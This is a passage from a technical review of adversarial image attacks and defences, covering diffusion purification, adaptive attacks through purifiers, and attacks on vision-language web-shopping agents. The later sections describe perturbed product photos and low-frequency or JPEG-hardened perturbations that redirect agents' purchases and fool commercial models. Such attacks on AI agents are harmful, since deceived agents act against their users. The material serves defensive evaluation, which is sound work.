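A successful adaptive attack is easy to check because it produces an image within the perturbation budget that the defended model misclassifies, and anyone can run the model on that image. If the defence is random, checking takes repeated runs, because one wrong answer may be chance. A successful attack puts an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy at that budget, but it does not rule out a benefit at smaller budgets or against attackers with less information.

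The check matters because attacks have bugs too. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr attacked the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence, but the first version of their attack produced perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage measured its changes from the output of the previous stage. A designer of the defence found the error. The evaluators now recommend saving the attacked images and testing them with a separate program that contains only the original defence and data.

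A failed adaptive attack is much weaker evidence about a defence than a successful one. The random defence on Imagenette had an apparent robust accuracy of 85%, 71% or 6%, depending on the attack, and the first two results gave no indication of how far accuracy would fall under the third attack. A designer can learn more from a failure by checking for the five warning signs and trying several unrelated attacks, but the true robust accuracy may still be lower than measured.

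A lower limit on robustness requires a mathematical guarantee. Randomized smoothing provides one by adding Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and taking the most common prediction. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the result, whatever attack produces it. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique quote guaranteed accuracies of 56% at a length of 0.5 and 20% at a length of 3. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows ℓ2 lengths of up to about 6.1 on a 224-by-224 image, so these guarantees do not cover the budgets in most of the tests above.

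## Diffusion purification: replacing the damaged frequencies with generated ones

Blur and JPEG remove fine detail without replacing it, so a filter strong enough to erase a perturbation also erases edges and textures that the model needs. Diffusion purification tries to avoid this loss. The defender adds random noise that masks the image's fine detail along with any perturbation, and a generative model then fills in plausible new detail.

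### How purification works

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. People mostly use such models to generate pictures, by starting from pure noise. Used as a defence, purification has three steps:

1. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the received image, up to a chosen level.
2. The diffusion model estimates the noise and removes a little of it, and repeats this until none is left.
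3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The first step follows the formula

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the received image, including any perturbation, and ε is noise drawn independently for each colour value, with a standard deviation of 1. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The defender stops adding noise at a level $t^*$, well before the image disappears.

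For CIFAR-10, *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 of 1,000 noise steps, which makes $\bar\alpha_t$ about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, the noise at each pixel has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels out of 255, about five times the size of an 8-level perturbation.

The noise has the same expected energy at every frequency, but a photograph does not. Pei and colleagues compare the two with a signal-to-noise ratio for each position $(u,v)$ in the spectrum:

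$$\text{SNR}_t(u,v) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,|x_0(u,v)|}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,|\epsilon(u,v)|}$$

Suppose the image's amplitude is 16 times the noise's at frequency 1 and falls as the inverse of frequency. The image and the noise then have equal amplitude at frequency 16, the highest in a CIFAR-10 image. Doubling the noise relative to the image makes them equal at frequency 8 instead. More noise therefore hides more of the image, starting with the highest frequencies, much like a low-pass filter. The diffusion model has to generate the hidden part from what is still visible.

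The noise hides the perturbation less well than the pixel-by-pixel comparison suggests. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, while a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Because the noise is spread over 3,072 independent directions, it typically moves the image by only about 0.16 along the direction of the perturbation. The perturbation is about ten times as large as that, so a program given the pattern could easily detect it. Purification therefore works only if the diffusion model removes the remaining pattern along with the noise instead of keeping it as part of the picture.

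DiffPure, a method from 2022, made diffusion the standard form of purification. Part of its appeal is that the defender can use a public diffusion model without retraining the classifier or assuming a particular attack. The defender's main choice is the noise level, $t^*$. Pei and colleagues list DiffPure results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255. Raising $t^*$ from 0.2 to 0.3 of the full noising process increased robust accuracy from 40.6% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell from 72.9% to 61.7%, and robust accuracy fell back to 41.7%.

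*DiffAttack* (2023) found a similar optimum on CIFAR-10, but attributed the weakness of low noise levels to the shorter process, which makes gradients easier for the attacker to compute. If so, some of the benefit of adding more noise may come from making gradients harder to compute, rather than from removing the perturbation better.

### Keeping the low frequencies of the input

Pei and colleagues designed their purifier, FreqPure, around their finding that the damage to an image, measured relative to its content, rises with frequency. They argue that ordinary purification disturbs the low frequencies for little benefit, because those are nearly intact. FreqPure therefore copies information from the received image at every denoising step:

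1. It takes the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image and computes the Fourier transform.
2. It replaces the amplitudes of the lowest frequencies with those of the received image.
3. It keeps the phases of the lowest frequencies within a small range around those of the received image.
4. It transforms the result back and continues denoising.

The method constrains phases more loosely than amplitudes because attacks disturb phases at all frequencies, so copying them exactly would preserve part of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the best settings kept the amplitudes at the 25 positions less than 3 from the zero frequency, and held the phases at the 9 positions less than 2 away to within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The diffusion model generates the remaining amplitudes and phases in the 1,024-position spectrum.

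The table shows percent accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged gradients over 20 random draws. The adversarially trained network is from 2021.

| Defence | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 56.8 | 63.6 | 81.5 |
| FreqPure | 92.2 | 59.4 | 77.4 | 89.1 |
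| Adversarial training | 88.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 | – |

A defense's robustness is no higher than the lowest figure in its row. By that measure, FreqPure is less than 3 points ahead of DiffPure and 4 points behind adversarial training. Its 14-point lead under AutoAttack is weaker evidence of robustness. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, so it should be at least as strong as plain PGD. It is against the adversarially trained network, but it is weaker than PGD against both purifiers, which suggests that it failed to find perturbations that exist.

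On ImageNet, FreqPure reached 59.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 48.2% for the best DiffPure setting and 39.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though the attack on FreqPure used only 20 steps. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because nobody can yet compute their gradients both accurately and quickly.

Pei and colleagues did not test an attack confined to the low frequencies, the obvious way to exploit this design. FreqPure restores the amplitudes of the lowest frequencies at every step, so it also restores any change an attacker has made to them. The protected band is narrow, which limits the damage, since Sharma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack was much weaker when confined to a similarly narrow band. But an attacker could also use the frequencies just above the band, where the image signal is strong and the diffusion model should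 be most likely to preserve its input.

### Noise adapted to the spectrum

MANI-Pure changes the noise instead of the denoising. Huang, Wu and colleagues report that perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies, where the image is weak, and conclude that the defender should add most of the noise there. They divide the spectrum of the received image into bands, compute the average amplitude $M_i$ in each, and give band $i$ the weight

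$$w_i = \frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Eight bands and a γ of about 1.8 worked well. With that γ, a band with a tenth of the amplitude of another gets about 63 times the weight. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map with one value per pixel, and the defender multiplies the Gaussian noise by this map.

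The argument requires noise concentrated at high frequencies, but the last step, as Huang, Wu and colleagues describe it, only varies the noise's strength across the image. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, multiplying each value by its own factor leaves the expected power equal at all frequencies. To concentrate the noise at high frequencies, the defender would have to apply the weights to its Fourier transform.

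The benefit of the new noise is also small. On CIFAR-10, with CLIP as the classifier, it raised DiffPure's accuracy under PGD from 85.6% to 86.3%, and FreqPure's from 90.2% to 91.0%. Each gain is about four of the 512 test images. The attacks were also too weak to rank the defences. PGD ran for ten steps and lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only one point. The 200-step attack of Pei and colleagues lowered it by 33 points, although on a different classifier.

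### Attacks on pixels, amplitude and phase

If purification mainly replaced high frequencies, it should do worse against perturbations at lower ones. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure against attacks that add a value to each pixel, multiply the amplitude of each frequency component, or shift its phase. Each attack seeks a small change that fools the classifier, with no fixed budget. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two transformers, at a noise level of 0.15.

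| Network | What the attack changes | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, then purified | Clean, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 1.2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Amplitude | 13.0 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Phase | 12.7 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| ViT-B | Pixels | 0.2 | 74.5 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B | Amplitude | 1.9 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| ViT-B | Phase | 1.9 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-B | Pixels | 0.1 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
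| Swin-B | Amplitude | 0.0 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Swin-B | Phase | 0.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |

The perturbations against ResNet-50 were mostly at high frequencies, while those against the transformers were mostly at middle and low frequencies. Purification undid the attacks on the transformers almost completely and left slightly more damage on ResNet-50, so its success against these attacks does not depend on the perturbation being high-frequency.

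However, the attackers did not know about the purifier, and Xie and colleagues found that attacks using the smallest effective change are easy to disrupt. Without a comparison with plain noise or blur, we cannot tell how much the diffusion model contributed. Amerehi and Healy also report that purification beat adversarial training, but the comparison is uneven because the attacks targeted the whole adversarially trained network but only the classifier in the purified systems.

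Purification also works on sound, with similar limits. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) protected programs that detect computer-generated speech. They purified each recording's spectrogram, which shows how strong each sound frequency is over time, and kept the original phases. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a program misses fakes as often as it rejects real speech. On one program, three attacks that ignored the defence raised this rate from 1.2% to between 47% and 62%. DiffPure lowered it to between 6% and 10%, but raised the rate on unattacked recordings from 1.2% to 4.1%. A purifier that treats frequency bands separately did about as well as DiffPure. The best method strongly purified only recordings whose scores changed under light purification,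 and kept the rate at 5% or less. Under an adaptive attack, the rate rose to 25% with this method and 27% with DiffPure, while simply rounding the sound values kept it at 17%.

### Attacks through the purifier

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, which may run a large network a hundred times in a row. Storing every intermediate result takes too much memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. DiffPure's evaluation reconstructed the intermediate results instead of storing them. Lee and Kim's experiments in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) indicated that this method overestimates robustness. They computed gradients through a shorter denoising process instead, as Pei and colleagues later did. *ADBM* (2024) judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient and computed the full gradient by storing a few intermediate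 results and recalculating the others.

In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found that earlier attacks also contained implementation errors. The attacks averaged over too few random draws, sometimes ran the network at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes, and omitted part of the gradient for purifiers that use the received image to guide the denoising. *DiffBreak* corrected these errors and used up to 128 draws per gradient on CIFAR-10.

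Kassis and colleagues also changed how successful attacks are counted. Most studies purify the final attacked image once and check the label. But purification is random, and an attacker can often resubmit an image that fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *DiffHammer* that a single test understates this risk. An image with a 10% chance of fooling the system on each attempt has a 65% chance of fooling it at least once in ten. With corrected gradients and this stricter count, Kassis and colleagues report that robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not comparable with accuracies from single tests, because a perturbation that rarely succeeds still counts against the defence. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the robustness.

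Low-frequency perturbations also defeated the majority vote. Kassis and colleagues reasoned that denoising dilutes large changes to individual pixels, so they adapted an attack on image watermarks that changes neighbouring pixels together. The adapted attack reduced robust accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) repeated it on CIFAR-10 and also measured 0.0% for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. It attributes the result to these perturbations being hard for a denoiser to remove because they resemble natural images. The purifier that *TARO* proposes did substantially better, but it is too new for others to have tested it.

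This result shows that a purifier can fail completely on perturbations outside the high frequencies. FreqPure would probably be no safer, because it deliberately copies the lowest frequencies of the input. The result does not show that low-frequency perturbations within 8/255 would do equal damage, because the attack limits the perceived difference between images instead of the change to each pixel.

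Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, so an attacker who follows gradients through it can steer its output. Defenders had argued that the model moves any input back towards natural images, so an attacker could at best evade it. The proof treats the network's weights as if they depended on the input. The weights do not actually change, so the theorem mostly restates what optimizing through the purifier means. It refutes the claim that purified images are natural by construction, but the measurements are better evidence of how much that matters.

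### Randomness as the source of robustness

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that most of the robustness comes from randomness, which hides the best direction of attack. The usual explanation is that the added noise drowns out the perturbation. They compared two versions of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, one that draws random numbers both when adding noise and when removing it, and one that draws them only when adding it. They then gave the attacker the exact random values that the defence would use.

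When the attacker knew only the values used to add noise, the first version kept much of its robustness and the second lost almost all of it. When the attacker knew all the values, the first version lost most of its robustness too. If the noise had erased the perturbations, knowing the noise values should not have helped the attacker so much. The attacker could find perturbations that survived both the noise and the denoising, so the diffusion model was not reliably removing them.

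Real attackers rarely know the random values in advance, and a perturbation fitted to one set of values may fail on another. The experiment therefore explains where the robustness comes from but doesn't show that it disappears in normal use. The result also fits Gao and colleagues' argument that training a classifier to handle a random transformation removes the protection it provides. A good denoiser has a similar effect, because it lets the classifier give the same answer with or without the noise.

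If randomness makes the best attack direction harder to find, averaging over more draws should help the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that under 20 steps of PGD, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 56.0% when the attacker used ten draws per step instead of one. The table lists these results with others for DiffPure on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Accuracy under attack |
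|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Wu and colleagues | PGD | 10 | 10 | 85.6% |
| Pei and colleagues | BPDA | 100 | 20 | 81.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | 20 | 1 | 69.0% |
| Pei and colleagues | AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 63.6% |
| Pei and colleagues | PGD | 200 | 20 | 56.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | 20 | 10 | 56.0% |
| *TARO* | Low-frequency attack | – | 20 | 0.0% |

The classifiers, diffusion models and gradient calculations differ between rows, and the last attack has a different kind of budget, so small gaps mean little. But the spread across rows is far larger than FreqPure's improvement of about 3 points over DiffPure under PGD. A new purifier's score is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless its designers ran the strongest of these attacks.

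### Perturbations that survive many purifiers

All these adaptive attackers knew which purifier the defender used. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether attackers need to know this. They ran PGD through a short diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then used the same perturbations against eight other purifiers. Every test used the same standard ResNet-50 classifier, a perturbation budget of 4/255, and 40 PGD steps with five draws per step. The table gives the percentage of 500 ImageNet-style images that the system misclassified.

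| Defence | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the short purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Averaging filter, 5 by 5 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise followed by blur | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The last five defences are diffusion purifiers. DiffPure looked almost perfect against the attack that ignored the defence, since the classifier also misclassified 4.8% of clean images after purification. But perturbations made for another purifier fooled the classifier on nearly two thirds of images despite DiffPure. The average attack success rate was 80.4%, or 79.5% excluding the undefended classifier. Each perturbation took about 2.3 minutes to compute.

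Transfer in the other direction was weak, with perturbations optimized through the averaging filter fooling the classifier behind DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. So a perturbation that survives blur usually does not survive purification, even though one that survives purification usually survives blur and JPEG. This would make sense if diffusion purifiers remove most of what a filter removes, and more. Wang, Zheng and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that different purifiers leave similar parts of an image sensitive to small changes. Their maps show where in the image those parts are, but not which frequencies survive.

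Their results also help explain why purifiers score highly under BPDA. When the attacker replaced the short purifier with the identity in the backward pass, the attack's success rate against DiffPure was only 15.8%. Diffusion changes even a clean image considerably, so the identity approximates it less accurately than it approximates JPEG compression.

The attacker in these tests had the exact classifier, so the results do not show that the perturbations would transfer to a different one. But an operator who uses a public classifier gains little by keeping the choice of purifier secret or picking one at random for each image.

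## Tests on vision-language models and agents

Most of the networks in the earlier tests label one picture at a small, fixed size. An agent built on a vision-language model reads a screenshot or photograph at full resolution and then acts, for example by choosing a product to buy. Its decision may depend on one small part of the page, such as a product photo. Websites tend to resize and compress the pictures that sellers upload. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the agent's defences therefore needs a perturbation that survives this processing, which may then survive a defender's JPEG compression too.

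Lin and colleagues tested defences under these conditions on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Their main test is a simulated web shop. Each 960 by 540 pixel page shows the name of a product to buy and five product cards, each with a photo, a number, a price and a rating. The attacker perturbs the photo on one wrong card by up to 64/255 to make the agent choose that product. The photo covers about 6% of the page. The second test uses TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. Here the attacker can change the whole photograph, but only by up to 8/255.

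The agent's product choices and the model's answers on TextVQA both depended on small regions of the image. When Lin and colleagues replaced the photo of the requested product with a blank, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about chance. Blanking another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%. On TextVQA, an attack restricted to the strokes of letters succeeded on 50% of images, compared with 5% for an attack on equally large areas without text.

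Attacks can also succeed more often when the perturbed region is larger. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the attacker's picture while keeping the perturbation budget at 16/255. Their attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture covered 2% of the screenshot, and 97.4% when it covered 10%.

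### The cost of purifying text

Diffusion purifiers usually work at the diffusion model's own resolution, which is 256 by 256 pixels for the model that Lin and colleagues used. Shrinking a 960-pixel-wide page to that size reduces an 8-pixel-wide letter to about 2 pixels wide.

Lin and colleagues compared two ways of purifying an image. One was to shrink it, and the other was to cut it into overlapping tiles, purify each tile at full resolution, and blend the results. They used DC-4, a fast version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier that runs the diffusion model four times. On TextVQA, shrinking lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points and tiling by 4.0. On the shop pages, the losses were 16.5 and 3.0 points.

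DC-4 reached the 4.0-point figure by taking the most common answer from 20 purified copies of each photograph. With a single copy, the average loss was 10.8 points. At 1.41 seconds per copy, 20 copies take about 28 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, which is slow for an agent that has to read many pages.

Tiling also worked less well on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking images lowered its TextVQA score by 58.8 points, and tiling lowered it by 26.5. Keeping images at full resolution avoids much of the damage to text, but the diffusion model can still redraw small letters incorrectly.

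On the shop pages, purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the entire page. Leaving the rest of the page alone does not avoid the loss, because the agent needs the same pixels that the attacker perturbs.

### Defences with the same clean accuracy loss

To compare defences fairly, Lin and colleagues chose settings for JPEG, bit-depth reduction and random noise that reduced clean accuracy on the shop pages no more than DC-4 did. They used JPEG at quality 60, three bits per colour value, and noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

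They then made eight perturbations for each of 60 shop pages, without using knowledge of the defences. Five were low-frequency. The other three were "web-hardened", meaning the attacker optimized them to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The table shows the results in percent, along with those of an adaptive attack. It includes some settings with larger clean accuracy losses for comparison.

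| Defence | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Robust accuracy, web-hardened | Robust accuracy, worst of all eight | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Bit-depth reduction, 3 bits | 3.0 | 40.0 | 36.7 | – |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8 | 30.0 | – |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | – |
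| DC-4 | 3.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 83.3 | 85.0 | 50.8 |

DC-4 kept 85.0% robust accuracy against web-hardened perturbations, while low-compute transformations with a similar loss of clean accuracy kept at most 40.0%. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 31 to 56 points. The result also held on 273 new pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% against the worst of the eight perturbations and the low-compute transformations kept at most 44.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding figures against web-hardened perturbations were 78.3% and 28.3%.

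Clean accuracy is matched only approximately. One page changes the estimated loss by half a point, and JPEG appeared to lose less accuracy at quality 60 than at quality 75 (3.0 points against 4.0), probably by chance. The main conclusion still holds, because none of the settings that need little compute kept more than 68.3%, however much clean accuracy they lost. Chance also explains why DC-4 scored higher against the worst of all eight perturbations than against three of them, since the purifier draws new noise on each run and its scores vary slightly.

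Low-frequency perturbations got past the preprocessors that Sharma and colleagues tested, but these results show that they do not always survive compression. The five low-frequency perturbations made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 41 of 60 pages. After Lin and colleagues halved the photo's resolution, compressed it with JPEG at quality 75, and enlarged it again, as a website might, these perturbations succeeded on only 2 pages. Web-hardened perturbations succeeded on 37 pages before this processing and 31 after it.

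### Adaptive attacks on the shop agent

The adaptive attacker in this test also knows the exact page the agent will see. The attack starts from the unaware attacker's perturbation and runs 60 steps of PGD through the defence. It approximates JPEG's gradient with BPDA and uses exact gradients for the purifiers.

This reduced robust accuracy with JPEG at quality 60 from 40.0% to 8.3%, and with DC-4 from 87.5% to 57.5%. Both defences lost about 30 percentage points, but this was most of JPEG's robust accuracy and only about a third of DC-4's, so most of JPEG's apparent robustness had depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

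The purifiers' figures are upper limits on their robustness, because the attack may have missed perturbations that would work. PGD had to backpropagate through several runs of the diffusion model on each tile, and it averaged over only two noise samples per step. It also ran for far fewer steps than the 1,000 or more that Sitawarin and colleagues needed.

Two checks by Lin and colleagues also suggest that the attack could be stronger:

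- They continued it to 180 steps on 20 pages and added a restart. Accuracy fell by a further 15 points for the purifier with one fixed noise level, though by only 2.5 points for DC-4. Accuracy in this check was also much higher than in the main test (97.5% for DC-4 after 60 steps, compared with 57.5%), so it may have left out the most damaging perturbations.
- They varied the budget on ten pages. Raising it from 8/255 to 24/255 did not lower DC-4's accuracy, which went from 70% to 75%. This is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, but ten pages are too few to be sure, and accuracy did fall to 30% at 128/255.

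The attack is in one respect stronger than a real seller's would be, because a seller does not know which other products will appear on the page.

### What JPEG and purification disrupt

JPEG's protection depended on which quality settings the attacker had prepared for. Lin and colleagues tested it on TextVQA at 8/255, first using a set of perturbations that included one designed to withstand JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. With JPEG at quality 20, outside that range, robust accuracy was 66.9%. It fell to 57.1% when they added a perturbation designed to withstand qualities from 10 to 95. At quality 50, close to the original range, the added perturbation only lowered robust accuracy from 47.9% to 47.1%.

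So part of JPEG's benefit came from a mismatch between the defender's setting and what the attacker had prepared for. The mismatch does not explain all of the benefit, because 57.1% is still well above the undefended model's 22.8%. Either JPEG at quality 20 destroys information the attack needs, or a longer attack would have done more damage.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether JPEG works by rounding perturbed coefficients back to their clean values. Suppose the rounding step for a DCT coefficient is $Q$, the clean coefficient is a distance $|r|$ from its rounded value, and the attack changes it by $d$. The coefficient is certain to round to its clean value if

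$$|d| < \frac{Q}{2} - |r|$$

If the step is 16 and the clean coefficient is 50, the coefficient rounds to 48 and $|r|$ is 2, so JPEG erases any change smaller than 6. For each attacked image, the researchers calculated the share of coefficients whose changes were small enough to be erased and compared it with the agent's accuracy after compression.

The rank correlation between the share of coefficients erased and whether the agent answered correctly was 0.19 on TextVQA and 0.26 on the shop pages. Both are reliably above zero, so erasing coefficients seems to help, but the share erased is a weak predictor. One reason may be that the calculation counts every coefficient equally, although the model probably relies on some much more than others. It also covers only brightness, not colour.

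For the purifiers, the total amount of noise mattered more than where it was added. Divide-and-Conquer normally adds extra noise to the 15% of the page that the model responds to most strongly. Removing this feature lowered DC-4's robust accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same. On the new pages, the difference was 1.6 points.

Estimating the strength of the perturbation did not help either. SSNI, a purifier that uses such an estimate to choose a noise level for each input, kept 56.7% robust accuracy, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate rose by only about 1% on photos with low-frequency perturbations, so it barely distinguished them from ordinary image content. SSNI did beat a fixed level equal to its own average, which kept 33.3%, but that average was too low to give much protection.

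Raising the purifier's fixed noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 of the full noising process increased robust accuracy against web-hardened perturbations from 51.7% to 83.3%, but also increased the loss of clean accuracy from 1.0 to 4.0 points. With the usual diffusion settings, a level of 0.2 means noise with a standard deviation of about 90 brightness steps relative to the image. Plain noise of 32 steps, without purification, lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points and gave only 48.3% robust accuracy. A purifier can use far more noise for a similar loss because the diffusion model then removes it.

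It is less clear how much of the perturbation the purifier removes. Lin and colleagues report that low-frequency perturbations kept a median "energy share" of 0.91 in the photo after DC-4, and 0.62 after purification at a fixed level of 0.4. These figures refer to the area of the photo, not to a band of frequencies. The first figure could mean that 91% of the perturbation's energy survived DC-4, in which case the purifier stopped most attacks without removing most of the perturbation. It could also mean that 91% of the surviving energy was inside the photo, which would not show how much survived.

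### JPEG against other attacks on agents

JPEG can appear much more or less effective against other attacks. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) attacked agents in a similar simulated shop with five fashion products per page. Their attack, PRAC, perturbs one product photo by up to 8/255 so that the model concentrates its attention on that photo. Attention determines how much each part of the input influences the output. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the agent chose the attacker's product.

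| Model | Clean photo | PRAC | PRAC, then JPEG at quality 75 | PRAC optimized through JPEG, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

On Qwen3-VL, JPEG cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, about the rate for a clean photo. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 worked just as well (20.6%), while darkening the image by 15 brightness steps left the rate at 89.3%. As in the trials of Kurakin and colleagues, the noise result suggests the perturbation was simply fragile, so JPEG may not have worked by removing high frequencies.

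Optimizing through a differentiable approximation of JPEG raised the attack's success rate to 53.3%. This reversed less than half of the drop that JPEG had caused, and even less on the other three models. JPEG may therefore offer some lasting protection at this small perturbation budget, but a better adaptive attack could reduce that protection.

Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG is a practical defence. Their more important concern is that compression may make small text harder to read, but they did not measure the loss of clean accuracy. They also object that JPEG changes some pixels by far more than the attacker's budget, which matters less because a defence does not have to stay within that budget.

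Lin and colleagues also ran PRAC on their own pages. The JPEG and blur settings from the PRAC study kept accuracy at 95.0% to 96.7% against PRAC, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against the web-hardened perturbations. The web-hardened attack had eight times the budget, so this comparison does not separate the effect of hardening from that of perturbation size. It does show that a defence's success against PRAC is a poor predictor of its performance against stronger attacks.

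JPEG also did poorly in the study by Han and colleagues, who attacked agents that choose among labelled items on a page. Compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 75.2%. The study included only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, so clean accuracy started at 100% and any random change in the agent's behaviour would count as a loss. With compression, it fell to 89.3%. The budget was 16/255, twice that of PRAC, and the models were mostly older, so several differences could explain why JPEG helped less.

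### Closed commercial models

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights has to rely on perturbations made on open models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering such perturbations towards lower frequencies helps. An attack succeeded if the commercial model's description of the perturbed picture resembled its description of a different picture chosen by the attacker. The perturbation budget was 16/255.

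The table compares the success rates, in percent, of their attack and the best earlier one. Tests without a defence used 1,000 pairs of pictures, and tests with a defence used 100.

| Model | Attack | No defence | JPEG, quality 75 | Mild blur | Cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Earlier | 64.5 | 70.7 | 21.0 | 67.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower-frequency | 76.8 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 83.0 |
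| GPT-5.4 | Earlier | 37.9 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Lower-frequency | 44.5 | 48.0 | 3.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Earlier | 47.5 | 45.0 | 13.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lower-frequency | 50.8 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 63.0 |

JPEG at quality 75 gave almost no protection against either attack. Some success rates were higher with JPEG than without it, probably because the sets of pictures differed. After JPEG, the lower-frequency attack's success rate was 9 to 13 points higher than the earlier attack's. But it was already 3 to 12 points higher without a defence, so surviving JPEG better can explain only part of the advantage. The two attacks also differ in ways other than frequency, and with 100 pairs, chance can move each figure by up to about 10 points.

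Yuan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the perturbation's lower frequencies, because a low-pass filter removes less of them. The results for blur do not fit this explanation well. The blur they used keeps about 57% of the amplitude of the finest horizontal stripes, and more of everything coarser. Yet it cut the lower-frequency attack's success rate from 76.8% to 29.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 44.5% to 3.0% on GPT-5.4. Either the attack still depended on very fine detail, or its effect on these models was easy to disturb.

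The attackers in this test did not optimize through the blur, so it may fail against attackers who do. The test also used ordinary photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Yuan and colleagues did not design their attack for screenshots full of text, and blurring those could reduce clean accuracy more than blurring photographs does.

### From simulated pages to deployed agents

Researchers carried out all these attacks, so the results do not show how often real sellers or website owners attempt them. Lin and colleagues built their own shops, as did Seip and Hein. Han and colleagues used 13 public websites, but they replaced the product pictures in a browser they controlled and never uploaded an attacked image. Their attack therefore did not have to survive a site's own resizing, compression or checks on new listings.

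Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, made agents buy an expensive product after a user asked for a cheap one. They report that their perturbations still worked after heavy JPEG compression. But the attacker in their tests knew where the product would appear on the screen, and they describe the study as a controlled benchmark rather than evidence about live shops.

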